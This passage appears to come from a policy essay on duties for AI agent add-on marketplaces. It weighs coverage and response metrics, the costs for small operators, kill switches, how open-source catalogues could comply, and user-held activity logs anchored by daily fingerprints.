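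Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to publish their coverage, which is the share of add-ons with verified publishers and clear access disclosures, and their response, which is the typical time they take to disable and remove a malicious add-on. An independent reviewer could check both figures against a sample of records.

Both figures could mislead even if accurate. A marketplace could verify 95% of its listings while the other 5% attracted most of the installations, so coverage should also be weighted by use. Response time depends on when measurement starts. The quick removal of the fake Paperclip skills would count as a success if measured from the report that prompted it, even though that report came late.

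Governments could enforce much of this without regulating AI models. Bouzoukas suggests that the FTC and state attorneys general bring consumer protection cases, and that public bodies buy agents only under contracts that require the marketplaces involved to keep adequate records. Such contracts would be quicker to introduce than a new law, but they would mostly improve the marketplaces that want government business.

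### Would the duties favour large operators?

Large companies often cope with regulation better than small ones. Bouzoukas accepts that minimum standards can protect established companies when complying comes to mean holding a proprietary certificate, but argues that small marketplaces can meet these six duties and that outsiders can verify compliance without special access.

This is convincing for signatures, version histories and access disclosures. ClawHub already keeps version histories and asks publishers to declare permissions, and software can automate most of the work.

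Fast removal costs more because someone has to be available at night and at weekends. If that took three people at €60,000 each, it would cost €180,000 a year. A marketplace with 100,000 paying customers could cover this with €1.80 from each, while one with 2,000 would need €90 from each. Lawmakers could give small marketplaces longer deadlines, just as the Digital Services Act exempts small platforms from some duties. Attackers might then prefer small marketplaces, so the longer deadlines should probably not apply to add-ons that can move money or read passwords.

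The kill switch creates a more serious problem for competition, because an operator can stop an add-on only if it has some control over the program that runs it. OpenAI has this control for plugins in ChatGPT. An independent catalogue whose skills run in several companies' agents lacks that control and would need help from those companies, which may run rival marketplaces. The duty would be fairer if the law also required makers of agent software to accept shut-down notices from any catalogue their users choose.

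### Could an open-source catalogue comply?

Bouzoukas doesn't discuss catalogues that are run by volunteers or offer everything for free. These have less money and often don't know who has installed what. Skills are also easy to copy, and the catalogue can't recall a skill's files once they are on the joinery's computer or in somebody else's repository under a new name.

European lawmakers have already made allowances for free software, such as exempting it from the AI Act's requirement for written agreements. A strict identity check could drive away hobbyists who have good reasons not to give their passports to a website. A less strict option is a digital signing key, which shows that the same person published two versions without revealing who that person is. But someone banned for publishing malware could create a new key in seconds, so anonymous publishing is harder to justify for skills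 that can access a bank account.

A catalogue could deal with copies by publishing a list of malicious versions, identified by digital fingerprint, for agents to check before they run a skill. Mozilla, a non-profit, does something similar for Firefox, using a blocklist to disable dangerous browser add-ons even after people have installed them. The list would cost little to host, but it would miss any copy with slightly altered text, and users could switch off the check.

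So an open catalogue could handle signatures, disclosures and a blocklist. It couldn't guarantee that a skill had stopped running everywhere, or tell every user about a removal, unless it started tracking installations. A reasonable rule would require it to warn the people it can reach and make the warning available to the software that everyone else uses.

### Who should hold the activity records?

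A full activity record for the joinery would show its suppliers, what it pays them and perhaps which bills are late. Many people would rather not give that to the marketplace operator, especially if it also trains AI models or sells competing products. Even a list of someone's add-ons can be revealing, for instance if one is for managing debts or a medical condition.

Putting the records in one place also makes them attractive to thieves. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that when several agents run on the same company's systems, information that was appropriate for each agent separately could be combined, or exposed in a single breach. A marketplace that logged everything its add-ons did would create the same risk for all its customers at once.

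Most of the detail could stay with the user. The joinery's own software could record which bills the agent opened and what it paid, while the operator kept only the add-on's name, version, permissions, and installation and disabling times. To guard against later tampering, the software could send the operator a daily digital fingerprint of the log, which would not reveal the contents. In a dispute, the joinery could release the relevant page, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. Both sides would delete their records after a fixed period, perhaps a year.

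This arrangement meets only part of Bouzoukas's test, because the operator could say which version was installed, what access it had and when it was disabled, but only the joinery could say what the agent had changed. That seems an acceptable compromise, provided that the joinery keeps its log. If the firm lost the log, or a malicious skill deleted it, the operator would be left with the fingerprint of a record that no longer exists.
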